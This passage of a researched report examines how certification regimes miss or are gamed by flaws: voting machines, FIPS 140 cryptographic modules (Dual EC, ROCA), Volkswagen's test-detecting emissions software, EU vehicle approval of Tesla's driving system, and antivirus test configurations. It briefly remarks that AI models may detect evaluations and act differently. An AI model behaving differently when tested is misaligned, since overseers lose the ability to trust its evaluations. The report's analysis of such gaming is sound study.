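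Within weeks, the attackers had defeated security protections on all three systems. The reviewers found that malicious software on one Diebold machine could spread through a county's central computer to the others. Bowen withdrew approval from the systems, then allowed their use under new conditions. Most polling places could have only one Diebold or Sequoia touch-screen machine, chiefly for disabled voters.

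Manufacturers and some county officials objected that the researchers had source code and ample access to the machines, with no poll workers watching. The objection is fair if the findings are used to estimate how likely an attack would be. But the weaknesses were real, and a certification laboratory, which also receives source code, could have looked for them. The review did not investigate whether anyone had exploited them in an election.

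The testing standards were partly responsible. The EAC's *Testing Requirements*, which is no longer current, explained that the 2002 and 2005 standards let laboratories bypass parts of a system that voters and officials would use in an election. It called for open-ended attacks by experts who did not have to follow a script. The certification manual now requires attempts to break in, but says that these "must not be open ended" or cause unacceptable delays. Laboratories must therefore concentrate on the threats they identify beforehand, and may miss unexpected flaws.

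### Checking the installed software

After finding uncertified software in 17 counties, California needed a way to tell which version a machine was running. A version number on the screen is poor evidence because altered software can display the old number. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the contents of a file, is much more reliable. The common method SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and changing even one letter in the file gives a completely different string. The chance that some other file happens to produce the same string is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

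The check works as follows:

1. After testing, the laboratory and manufacturer make a "trusted build". They convert the tested source code into a working program under controlled conditions.
2. The laboratory calculates a hash for each file and deposits the files and hashes with the EAC.
3. The manufacturer supplies a tool that calculates hashes on machines in use. Where possible, the computer starts from a separate disc or drive, so that the installed software cannot interfere.
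4. A county official runs the tool and compares its results with the deposited hashes. Any different, missing or unexpected file needs an explanation.

A match shows that the installed files are identical to the certified ones. It does not show that the certified software is secure, and the systems that California's researchers broke into could have passed this check.

The official also needs to run the check independently. Around 2020, state examiners in Texas reported that staff from Election Systems & Software (ES&S), the largest US manufacturer, had been performing it for counties. A company's employees should not be the ones to verify its installation, because the company may have installed the wrong version, by mistake or on purpose. The examiners also found that the ES&S tool could report a match when no valid comparison had taken place. This made a reported match unreliable, but the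 findings did not show that anyone had altered the software.

The EAC's manuals require laboratories to test these tools. A good test would include a changed file and a missing list of hashes, because a faulty tool may still give the right result when nothing is wrong. The agency also reviews systems in the field to check that counties are using them as certified, according to its *NOC 26-01* (2026).

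### Small changes and urgent patches

Full certification is slow for a correction to a few lines of code. In *NOC 19-01*, the EAC allowed a shorter process for minor software changes, citing new cybersecurity threats and changing local requirements. Under the manual, such a change must not alter the counting logic, accuracy or overall configuration, or reduce security. A laboratory should be able to review it in less than about 100 hours.

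Unlike the maker of a medical device, a voting machine manufacturer cannot decide by itself that a change is minor. It sends a laboratory a description of the change and its reasons for calling it minor. The laboratory decides independently, and the EAC must then approve the change in writing. The EAC approved a minor change to the ClearVote 2.5 system in January 2026. Larger changes, called modifications, require tests of the altered parts, anything they affect, and the system as a whole.

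A modification receives a new certification number, but a minor change does not. Two counties may therefore have systems with the same name and number but slightly different software. An official checking the hashes has to know which minor changes each machine has received.

If a fault appears just before an election, the manufacturer and the state's chief election official can ask the EAC for an emergency waiver. They must show that the system cannot be used without the modification, that there is no time for normal certification, and that state law requires federal certification. The laboratory does as much testing as it can. The waiver expires 60 days after the election, and the manufacturer must submit the modification for full testing.

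This gives states a lawful option when machines freeze, as they did in Georgia. It is less suitable for a newly discovered security flaw, because the machines would still work and so might not qualify. Version 3.0 of the manual accepted requests up to five calendar days before an election but gave the EAC five business days to answer, so approval could arrive after the vote. Version 3.1 removes the time limits and shortens the deadline for reporting malfunctions from 15 days to two, according to a summary of its revisions.

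Security updates can also conflict with the separate rules for approving cryptographic software. In June 2026 the EAC ruled that its newest guidelines require encryption components to have an active federal validation, though it allowed some exceptions until January 2027.

### The laboratory rules of March 2026

The EAC's commissioners approved a new manual for laboratories on 6 March 2026. According to *Approving VSTL Program Manual Version 3.1* (Hicks, 2026), the manual abolishes waivers for conflicts of interest and prohibited practices, such as helping to develop a system and then testing it. A laboratory or employee involved in testing a system may not have a financial interest in the result.

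But under the manual, a contract to test a system is not itself a conflict of interest. Without that exception, no laboratory could accept a manufacturer's money. A laboratory may still worry that it will lose the next contract if it fails a system. The rules reduce this pressure during a test. The manufacturer cannot switch laboratories without permission, and if testing stops early, the same laboratory must test the system when the manufacturer resubmits it. All substantive discussions about cost, testing and results must be in writing. The manufacturer can still choose a different laboratory for its next product.

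If the EAC finds a failure at a laboratory, the laboratory can contest the finding or propose a remedy. The EAC can suspend the laboratory for not carrying out the remedy, but only the commissioners can revoke its accreditation, by a vote.

That last rule matters to a dispute over past elections, in which some people argued that voting systems lacked valid certification because a laboratory's accreditation certificate was out of date or had the wrong signature. An earlier manual had added to the confusion by stating that accreditation "expires on the date annotated" on the certificate. In 2021 the EAC explained that the date only marked when a reassessment was due, and it removed expiry dates from the certificates. The 2026 manual includes this explanation and lets the chair delegate the signing. A late reassessment might justify examining a laboratory's work, but it is not evidence that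 a machine miscounted votes.

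## Cryptographic modules and the cost of fixing a certified flaw

Encryption software for the US government is certified under a rule much like the one for voting machines. A certificate covers particular versions of a product, and changed code is uncertified until a laboratory and a government office have reviewed it. In encryption, though, many changes fix security holes that attackers may already know about. An organisation may have to choose between certified software with a known hole and corrected software without a certificate.

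### FIPS 140 and Common Criteria

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, create keys and produce digital signatures. A module can be a chip, a sealed box or a software library. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must by law use modules validated against the standard. NIST and its Canadian partner set up the validation programme in 1995. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), each government office had to assess encryption products on its own, without common requirements.

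The vendor hires a private laboratory accredited by NVLAP, the programme that also assesses voting machine laboratories. The laboratory runs the module's algorithms on fixed inputs and compares the results with known answers. It also works through a list of requirements, each with instructions on what the vendor must supply and what the tester must do. Government reviewers check the laboratory's report and issue the certificate, so the laboratory the vendor pays does not make the final decision.

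Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating many kinds of security products, including smart cards and firewalls. The vendor writes a "security target" that describes the product's security functions and the threats it should resist. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that document, and a certification body, often a government agency, decides whether to certify it. The evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, indicate how thorough the evaluation was. A high level doesn't prove that a product is hard to break, because the security target may leave out an important threat.

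### What happens when a line of code changes

The Go Cryptographic Module, a library for programs written in the Go language, has a typical FIPS 140 certificate. NIST's regularly updated website, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), lists the library at level 1, the lowest of four security levels, with an end date of 12 November 2031. The certificate lists the approved algorithms and refers to the record of their tests. It applies only when the module runs in its approved mode and gives no assurance about the strength of keys that users load from elsewhere.

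A separate document identifies the operating systems and hardware on which the laboratory tested the module. Hurst (2026) explains in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* that the same module on a different system is outside the tested configuration, although the rules let vendors and users vouch for some of these moves themselves.

If the vendor changes the code, the new version needs its own approval. A hash check like the one for voting machines would flag a one-character repair just as it would flag sabotage. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard, the amount of retesting depended on the change. The testing laboratory atsec described the rules in *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020). If more than 30% of the security-relevant parts had changed, the vendor needed the equivalent of a new validation. Fixes for publicly listed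 vulnerabilities had a faster route, in which the laboratory reran the relevant tests, NIST waived its fee, and the certificate kept its old end date.

### The generator that passed its tests but could not run

In December 2013 the OpenSSL project, which maintains a free encryption library that much of the web relies on, disclosed a fault in its validated module. The fault was in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator. Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys.

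*A new Dual EC DRBG flaw* (Edge, 2014) recounts why Dual EC already had a bad reputation. Whoever chose its constants could have kept a matching set of secret numbers that would let them predict its output after seeing only 32 bytes. Many people suspected the US National Security Agency, which had pressed for the generator's adoption. OpenSSL included it because an unnamed sponsor paid for all four generators in a NIST standard, but left it off by default. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* reports that the security company RSA made it the default in its BSAFE libraries.

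Stephen Checkoway and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University found that any program that tried to use OpenSSL's version of the generator would crash or stall. The fault had been there since OpenSSL first added the generator, so almost certainly nobody had ever used that version.

FIPS 140-2 required a random number generator to compare each block of output with the previous one, as a crude check that it had not become stuck. The first block has no predecessor, so OpenSSL's code produced an extra block to use only for the comparison. But the code did not then update the generator's internal state, so the next block was identical to the extra one and the generator failed the check.

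Edge writes only that the module passed its tests "somehow", but the module's source code suggests how. The laboratory's test checks a generator's output against known answers, and discarding a block would make the output differ from them. In test mode, the code therefore skipped both the extra block and the comparison. The generator worked in the laboratory, but a single test that called the module the way an ordinary program does would have exposed the fault. Edge considers whether a developer disabled the generator on purpose, but admits that the idea may be far-fetched, and a mistake is much more likely.

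The bug report included a one-line fix, but OpenSSL decided not to apply it. Changing the certified code would have invalidated the certificate, and repairing the generator required about as much retesting as removing it. NIST had by then advised against using Dual EC, so the project planned to delete it from the next version. That was sensible, since the broken generator was safer than a working one. But the same rule would have delayed the repair of an algorithm that people depended on.

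OpenSSL's project manager, Steve Marquess, said the validation testing "isn't very useful for catching 'real world' problems". He also reported that the laboratory had insisted on the suspect constants, because a module with its own constants would not comply with the standard. The laboratory was applying the standard correctly, so a stricter or more independent laboratory would have made the same demand.

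### A known hole or no certificate

OpenSSL's module 3.1.2 is certified under FIPS 140-3 until March 2030, but it has a flaw in how it makes ECDSA signatures, a common type of digital signature. Small differences in signing time may help an attacker work out the secret key. OpenSSL corrected the flaw in version 3.1.8, though in September 2026 the certificate still covered only 3.1.2. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* advises users of the certified module not to make these signatures where an attacker could be running code in the same data centre, which a company renting servers from a large cloud provider can hardly rule out.

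Suppose that company stores data for a federal agency. If it keeps 3.1.2, it has to accept the flaw or stop using ECDSA. Version 3.1.8 is almost certainly safer, but installing it means losing the validation, and NIST regards data protected by unvalidated encryption as unprotected. The rule exists because an agency cannot examine every patch that a vendor calls harmless, and a hurried correction to encryption code can introduce a worse fault.

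The company may not have a choice. Hurst points out that some manufacturers build the encryption library into their programs, so updating the server's copy does not update the one those programs use. The company then has to wait for the manufacturer, which may be waiting for OpenSSL's next certificate.

OpenSSL limits the problem by keeping the certified module small. Under its support policy, users can combine an old certified module with a newer version of the surrounding library. Of the 99 vulnerabilities it had listed since version 3.0, nine definitely affected the module. OpenSSL could release most of the other fixes without changing the certificate.

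For flaws inside the module, the policy is to use the programme's special route for vulnerabilities, which adds the corrected version to the existing certificate. This can still take months. OpenSSL released version 3.0.9 in May 2023 with a fix for a minor flaw on some ARM processors, and OpenSSL (2024) announced the following January that this version had been added to the certificate.

Many vendors seem not to try to update their validated modules. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found no recorded update for 324 (78%). That figure somewhat overstates the neglect, because a recently validated module may not have needed a correction, and a vendor may seek a new certificate for its next version instead of updating the old one. Peter Hesse, a reader of the article, blamed the rules, which let a vendor avoid the cost and delay of revalidation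 by leaving a bug unfixed.

### The queue and the retirement of old certificates

The validation programme began reviewing modules under the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in 2022, and soon fell behind. By early 2024 only 19 had completed the process, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, and the programme offered provisional certificates to modules that had been waiting since before January. Lawlor (2025), from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, said in an October conference talk that this had not shortened the wait much, and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people for 236 modules. The programme planned to review simpler modules less fully and to clear its queue by mid-2026.

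NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules on 30 November 2026. Of the 172 that it named, only 13 were waiting for a review to begin, and nine of those had joined since late October. Most of the others were under review or waiting for a laboratory or the programme to resolve comments, which can take months. The list does not give an average waiting time, but sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* tracked one Amazon module until June 2026. That module spent at least 377 days on the list, including 301 before it left its first waiting stage.

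OpenSSL 3.5 took longer. The project released it in April 2025 and submitted version 3.5.4 for validation that October (OpenSSL, 2025). By Hurst's account, the certificate arrived in November 2026, about 19 months after the release. It covers version 3.5.9. OpenSSL had corrected two vulnerabilities in the module since 3.5.4, so the code was not completely frozen during the wait.

Delays also hold back new protection. OpenSSL 3.5 includes algorithms meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. Hurst found that by December 2026 only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main such algorithms.

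On 21 September 2026, NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a "Historical" list, although the certified software had not changed. Ivezic (2026) described the move that day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that the modules continued to work, but that agencies should not include them in new purchases.

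The retirement created a similar dilemma for companies whose new module was still in the queue. FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, gave them three options. They could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the historical one, or adopt the new one before its approval. Either of the last two options required the company to record an open vulnerability and manage the risk. FedRAMP wrote that it otherwise "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". This policy lets companies run newer code openly, but each must judge a risk that the certificate was supposed to settle.

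### Weak keys from certified chips

In October 2017 researchers at CRoCS, a security research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, disclosed a weakness they called ROCA in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. According to CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria, the latter at EAL5+ (EAL5 with some extra requirements).

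The chips created keys for RSA, an encryption method whose public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can recover the primes can read the owner's messages or forge the owner's signature. To find primes quickly, Infineon's software used only numbers of the form

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M),

where k and a are random and M is a fixed number, the product of the first 126 primes for a typical 2048-bit key. An attacker who guesses a knows the remainder when p is divided by M, and a technique published by Don Coppersmith in the 1990s can then recover the rest. There are far too many values of a to try, but the researchers replaced M with one of its smaller divisors, which left few enough guesses to be practical.

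Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, cite the researchers' estimate that breaking a 2048-bit key takes less than 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. With a thousand cores, an attacker would need about five weeks at most. Estonia used the chips in its national identity cards. According to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), the country blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates for them, and officials had found no evidence of identity theft.

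These keys would have passed any ordinary functional test, because the numbers were prime and encryption worked. The CRoCS researchers found the pattern by analysing keys, without Infineon's design documents. Evaluators at that level of Common Criteria normally receive detailed design information, so they probably had better access than the researchers. The evaluators seem to have lacked a reason to ask whether the formula left enough randomness, or the mathematical expertise to answer.

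### Payment terminals and the choice of laboratory

Shops use PIN entry devices to read a customer's card and PIN. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) attacked two widely used certified models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had sensors to detect anyone opening the case, but the researchers could tap the poorly protected connection between the card and the terminal without triggering them. On the Ingenico, a bent paperclip pushed through an opening at the back was enough. A criminal could record card details and PINs this way while the terminal continued to work normally.

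Drimer and colleagues blamed the incentives in certification as well as the design. Vendors choose and pay the laboratory, so they can choose a lenient one. Cardholders suffer from a bad certification decision but have no say in who does the testing.

The Gujarat experiment makes this argument plausible, but two weak terminals cannot establish it, because the terminal study had no comparison with laboratories that someone else had chosen. An honest laboratory could also have missed the flaw. Most of the individual protections worked as intended, and the attack exploited a gap between them. A laboratory that checked each protection against its own requirement could have missed that gap, because finding it required looking for the easiest way into the terminal, as a thief would.

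### What the programmes promise, and faster patches

The programmes say in their defence that they test products against a stated standard and do not promise security. NIST's manual describes its work as conformance testing that increases assurance, and each certificate states its limits. This fairly answers the complaint that certified products still have flaws, because no laboratory can find them all. It is less convincing for Dual EC, where the certified generator did not run at all. Buyers also have some reason to expect more from a certificate, since the government treats encryption without one as no protection.

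Faster testing would help with flaws that appear later. atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* reports that NIST is working with laboratories and vendors to automate parts of validation. Hesse suggested rerunning the automated algorithm tests after every correction and publishing how out of date each certificate is. Rerunning the tests would catch a patch that broke an algorithm, but known-answer tests alone would still miss a fault like the one in Dual EC.

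The EU's new scheme based on Common Criteria, EUCC, which has accepted applications since February 2025, goes further. A vendor can have its procedure for making and distributing patches evaluated along with the product. If the vendor then confirms a critical vulnerability, it may release the correction immediately, provided it sends the patch to the laboratory within five working days. The laboratory re-evaluates the product while customers use the corrected version. Small changes that the vendor planned in advance can also go out before the laboratory reviews them, much like updates under an FDA change control plan.

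A major change to fix a less serious flaw still has to go through the ordinary process first. This may tempt vendors to call flaws critical, though few will probably do so lightly because it is embarrassing. A faulty patch could also reach customers before any outsider has tested it. For a critical flaw, that risk is usually smaller than the risk of leaving customers exposed for eight months, which is how long OpenSSL's minor correction took to reach its certificate.

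## Diesel cars that recognised the test and vehicles updated after approval

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and fully controlled the cars' pollution only during them. Laboratories that followed the prescribed procedure measured the cars correctly and passed them. Researchers found the excess pollution by driving the cars on public roads, and the EU later made road tests part of vehicle approval.

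After a car is approved, its maker can now also replace its software by sending an update over a mobile network. Under UN Regulation 156, authorities audit the maker's process for doing this. Tesla's supervised driving system is a difficult case for such rules. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it in April 2026 and approved changes to it in November.

### Type approval and American certification

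In the EU, a maker may not sell a new car model until a national authority has granted it type approval, which covers every car built to the approved design. The maker can apply in any member state, and an ordinary approval from one country is valid in all of them. The maker also chooses and pays the technical service, a testing laboratory that the authority has designated. Authorities earn fees from approval work and carmakers can take that work elsewhere, so an authority may not want to be known as stricter than its neighbours.

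American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting safety standards, and the regulator checks cars already in use, as RDW explains. For emissions, however, a maker tests its own prototypes, sends the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and cannot sell the model until the agency certifies it. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory.

Makers must also tell the EPA about software that adjusts the emission controls. According to Scientific American, most cars have such software, for example to give the engine more power on a steep hill, and it can be legal. It becomes an illegal "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in normal driving conditions, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage.

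### How the software told a test from a drive

In the main American emissions test, the FTP-75, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published speed profile. The test takes about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 km. Every model gets the same test, which makes the results comparable and stops a laboratory from favouring one maker, but engineers know in advance exactly what a car under test will do.

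In 2017 Contag, Li and colleagues explained in *How They Did It* how Volkswagen exploited this. They analysed software from the engine's control computer, along with technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. Bosch made the computer and apparently wrote all the code, while carmakers set its numerical values. The code called its test detector the "acoustic condition", and it worked roughly as follows:

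1. When the engine started, the computer chose test mode if temperatures and air pressure were within wide limits. Almost any drive met them. The lowest permitted pressure is typical of an altitude of 2,000 metres.
2. The computer then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed. For each official test it knew, it stored the smallest and largest distance that a car should have covered at each moment.
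3. The car stayed in test mode as long as it kept within the limits of at least one stored profile. Three of the later profiles also required the steering wheel to stay within 20 degrees of straight ahead, apart from very brief turns.
4. Once the car had strayed from every profile, the computer switched to road mode.

In symbols, let d(s) be the distance covered after s seconds, and let L_i and U_i be the lower and upper limits for profile i. At time t the car was still in test mode if, for at least one i,

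L_i(s) ≤ d(s) ≤ U_i(s) for every s up to t.

The software kept the car in test mode until there was evidence that it was not being tested. For example, a driver who covers 18 km in ten minutes on a motorway has already gone farther than the whole FTP-75 test cycle, which rules out that profile. Defaulting to test mode was safer for Volkswagen because running clean on a short shopping trip did the company little harm, whereas a car that switched to road mode in a laboratory would fail the test.

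The switch changed how the engine injected fuel and could change how much exhaust it fed back into the cylinders. Feeding back more exhaust reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's lungs, but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. In road mode the company could reduce wear on the filter, but the cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit.

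Volkswagen developed the device over many years. Contag and colleagues found no distance profiles in the software versions they obtained from before May 2007, but found seven and then ten in later versions. An automatic search found likely test detectors in 406 of 926 versions. The researchers used whatever versions they could get, so this count does not show what share of cars had a detector.

A defeat device can be much simpler. In the early 1990s, General Motors made some Cadillacs run a dirtier fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, because laboratories tested with it off. The Fiat 500X cleaned out its NOx trap less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the European laboratory test of the time took about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had said its diesels had no mechanism to detect a test, but a timer works without one if it is set to run longer than the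 test. In a 2025 talk, Domke and Burger described reverse-engineering the software of dozens of engine computers. Courts usually agreed that the suspicious code was a defeat device.

### Measuring the cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars on American roads. The university received about $69,000, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), who took part in the work. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results for three cars carrying portable measuring equipment. The five routes in California included a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The researchers also took two of the cars to the California regulator's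 laboratory.

| Car | NOx on the five routes, as a multiple of the US limit | Result on the official cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 | Passed, at about half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 | Passed, at under 40% of the limit |
| Third car, with urea injection | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road | Not tested |

None of the cars showed a fault code, and all began the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The researchers also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, and it averaged six times the limit over the trip. It met the limit on flat roads at a steady motorway speed, so a short, easy road test might not have revealed the problem either.

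The third car shows that existing technology could come close to the limit in most driving. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three vehicles, and did not name the makers. The university confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that two were Volkswagens. California's regulator had already pursued the discrepancy, and on 18 September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of cheating. The company admitted within days that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

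### Why a correct test could not find it

The two Volkswagens passed in a government laboratory that their maker had neither chosen nor paid. Having an independent party pay the laboratory, as in the Gujarat experiment, would therefore not have exposed the defeat device during the prescribed test. Better instruments or more repetitions would only have confirmed the low readings, because the cars' emissions really were low during the test.

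A laboratory could have learned more by departing from the procedure, for example by turning the steering wheel on the rollers or stretching the speed profile until the distance no longer matched that of the standard test. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* later set out a similar seven-step method, which uses vehicle tests to find suspicious changes without reading the code. A laboratory paid by carmakers has little reason to run such tests. The rules did not require them either, and a bad result on an altered cycle would only have justified further investigation.

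Inspecting the software is difficult. Contag and colleagues already knew roughly what to look for and had internal documents not meant for the public. Their search tool recognised distance profiles like Volkswagen's but was not designed to find a timer like Fiat's.

Any product that can recognise a fixed test can behave differently during it. This includes AI models, which may detect that they are being evaluated. Some antivirus companies sent testers a specially configured version of their software, so it did not need to recognise the test.

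### Road tests and new powers for the EU

European governments had worried about diesel emissions since 2011. ICCT (2014) reported that an EU working group was already preparing road tests for new cars, a year before the Volkswagen scandal. After the scandal, Britain, Germany and France tested almost 150 diesel models in realistic driving. According to an article from the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. The makers mostly claimed that the software responsible was legally exempt, rather than hiding it. Volkswagen's detector was therefore an extreme case of a much wider problem, and banning test detection alone would not have removed most of the pollution.

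Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a test on public roads, using portable equipment, as well as the laboratory test. Traffic and weather make each drive different, so software can't recognise the road test by a fixed speed profile. The EU at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road and later reduced this to 1.43 times, partly to allow for measurement error. The rules also limit the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that count, and a car may pollute more outside them. Software could still check for other signs of a test, such as the weight of the equipment on the back of the car.

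The EU also strengthened checks on cars in use and let independent laboratories carry them out. Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each country to test a minimum number of vehicles from its market every year. The European Commission can test cars itself, order recalls, and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also takes part in assessing technical services and can make a country restrict or withdraw a service's designation.

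These powers address a problem that the Fiat 500X exposed. German tests found high emissions, but Italy had approved the car and defended it, and under the old rules Germany could not withdraw another country's approval. Carmakers can still choose their authority and technical service, although choosing a lenient one is now riskier.

Road testing appears to have reduced NOx emissions from diesel cars. Roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars have recorded far lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the road test than from those approved just before it. This is good evidence because neither the driver nor the software is warned of the measurement. It is harder to tell whether the powers over technical services have made laboratories stricter, because nobody measured strictness before and after the reform.

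### Auditing the update process

Volkswagen's device was already in the cars when authorities approved them. UN Regulation 156 covers software installed after approval. In the EU, it has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024.

A maker must first show an authority or technical service that it has a sound system for managing updates. The maker has to know which software is in which car, which parts depend on one another, and whether an update could affect safety or anything covered by an approval. It also has to protect updates against tampering and make sure a failed installation leaves the car in a safe state. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

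The regulation ties approved software to an identifier called an RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of the relevant UN regulation. A car's steering software, for example, has an identifier for Regulation 79. An inspector can read the identifier through the car's diagnostic socket or, if the car does not store it, use the software versions the maker has declared.

A maker that wants to change the colours on the map display checks that the update affects no approved function, records its reasoning, and releases the update. If an update instead makes the car steer more sharply to stay in its lane, the maker must go to the approval authority first. The authority may decide that the existing approval still covers the change, extend the approval after further tests, or require a new one. An extension or a new approval also requires a new identifier.

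As with medical devices, the maker is the first to judge whether a change matters. The identifier is a label that the maker assigns, so it is closer to the version number on a voting machine's screen than to a hash, although makers must protect it from alteration and keep data for checking each version. It would not have exposed Volkswagen, because a car with the defeat device would have had exactly the software that the authority approved.

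### What RDW tested before approving Tesla's system

Tesla's FSD Supervised steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and motorways while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Sensors monitor the driver's eyes, and the system temporarily locks the driver out after repeated inattention. RDW approved it on 10 April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, according to Electrek (2026). For features that the existing rules did not allow, RDW used an EU exemption for new technology, which requires evidence that the product is at least as safe as the rules intend. The approval was valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries could recognise it.

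The review took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists over 1,000 test runs by the authority, on test tracks and public roads, and more than 3,000 hours of testing. RDW also used data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system. It compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not, and its data experts checked Tesla's statistics. Tesla carried out 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, according to The Next Web (2026).

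This was much more than a single fixed cycle, and software cannot easily recognise a test in busy traffic. But RDW keeps some of the evidence confidential because it contains Tesla's commercial secrets. Its explanation does not describe who drove the two groups of cars or the roads they used, and a careful test driver on easy roads could make any system look good. RDW also softened its conclusion from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

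By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands, without what RDW considered a relevant incident. The true incident rate could still be as high as one per 8 million km at 95% confidence. The Netherlands has roughly one road death per 200 million km, so the distance driven was too short to show whether the system makes fatal crashes more or less common. Very frequent serious failures are unlikely, however, at least while a driver is supervising. RDW required monthly reports instead of the usual yearly ones, and in November it said that it had not had to intervene over any relevant incident, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

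Reuters reported in June that Tesla had also given RDW safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). He said the disputed claim had played no part in RDW's assessment (Nieuws.nl, 2026, *Karremans zet vraagtekens bij claim Tesla, maar zonder gevolgen*). Emails later showed that Tesla had pressed RDW to scale back its review and had objected to a bill of €365,000 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). The emails are good evidence that a paying applicant put pressure on RDW, but not that RDW gave in.

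### The speed setting and later versions

The system RDW approved let drivers set a speed up to 50% above the legal limit. Sweden's transport administration urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to speed (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the setting was unlawful. The dispute was over whether the rules allowed the function, which worked as Tesla intended, so more test runs could not have settled it.

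Tesla then asked to change the speed margin, and on 3 November RDW approved a cap of 10%, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts, and the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) said RDW had concluded that the update would not harm how the car drives and that the existing approval still applied without amendment. RDW notified the nine other countries that had accepted its approval, and Tesla could send the update to cars remotely.

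This is how the European rules should work when an update alters an approved function, since the authority assessed the change before drivers received it. But this case was easy because the update tightened a limit and changed some default settings, and RDW could predict its effect fairly well. A retrained neural network might drive differently in situations that nobody has listed, and RDW would have to decide how many of its 1,000 test runs to repeat. If it repeated only a few and missed a new fault, it would learn of the fault from the monthly reports only after drivers had the software. European Teslas already run different versions from American ones, so RDW cannot rely only on experience from the United States.

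The member states make the next decision. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026). A committee of national representatives may vote on EU-wide authorisation on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). Approval needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population (ARY News, *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*). Germany had made its support conditional on the new name and the 10% cap, so the November update also removed an obstacle to approval.

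If the committee agrees, the European Commission must also start adapting the general rules to allow such systems. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* objects that the committee would in effect make policy for every carmaker in private. If the EU refuses authorisation, RDW must revoke its provisional approval six months later.

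## Antivirus products submitted for testing in a special configuration

In April 2015 three European laboratories accused Qihoo 360, a Beijing company whose PC security products had about 500 million monthly users, of sending them antivirus software with different settings from those most customers received. The software worked and the laboratories measured it correctly, but few people used it with the settings they tested. Antivirus companies don't need a certificate to sell their products, but they enter private laboratories' tests because good rankings attract customers, who can't easily judge how many viruses a program misses.

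### Why an antivirus test is hard to repeat

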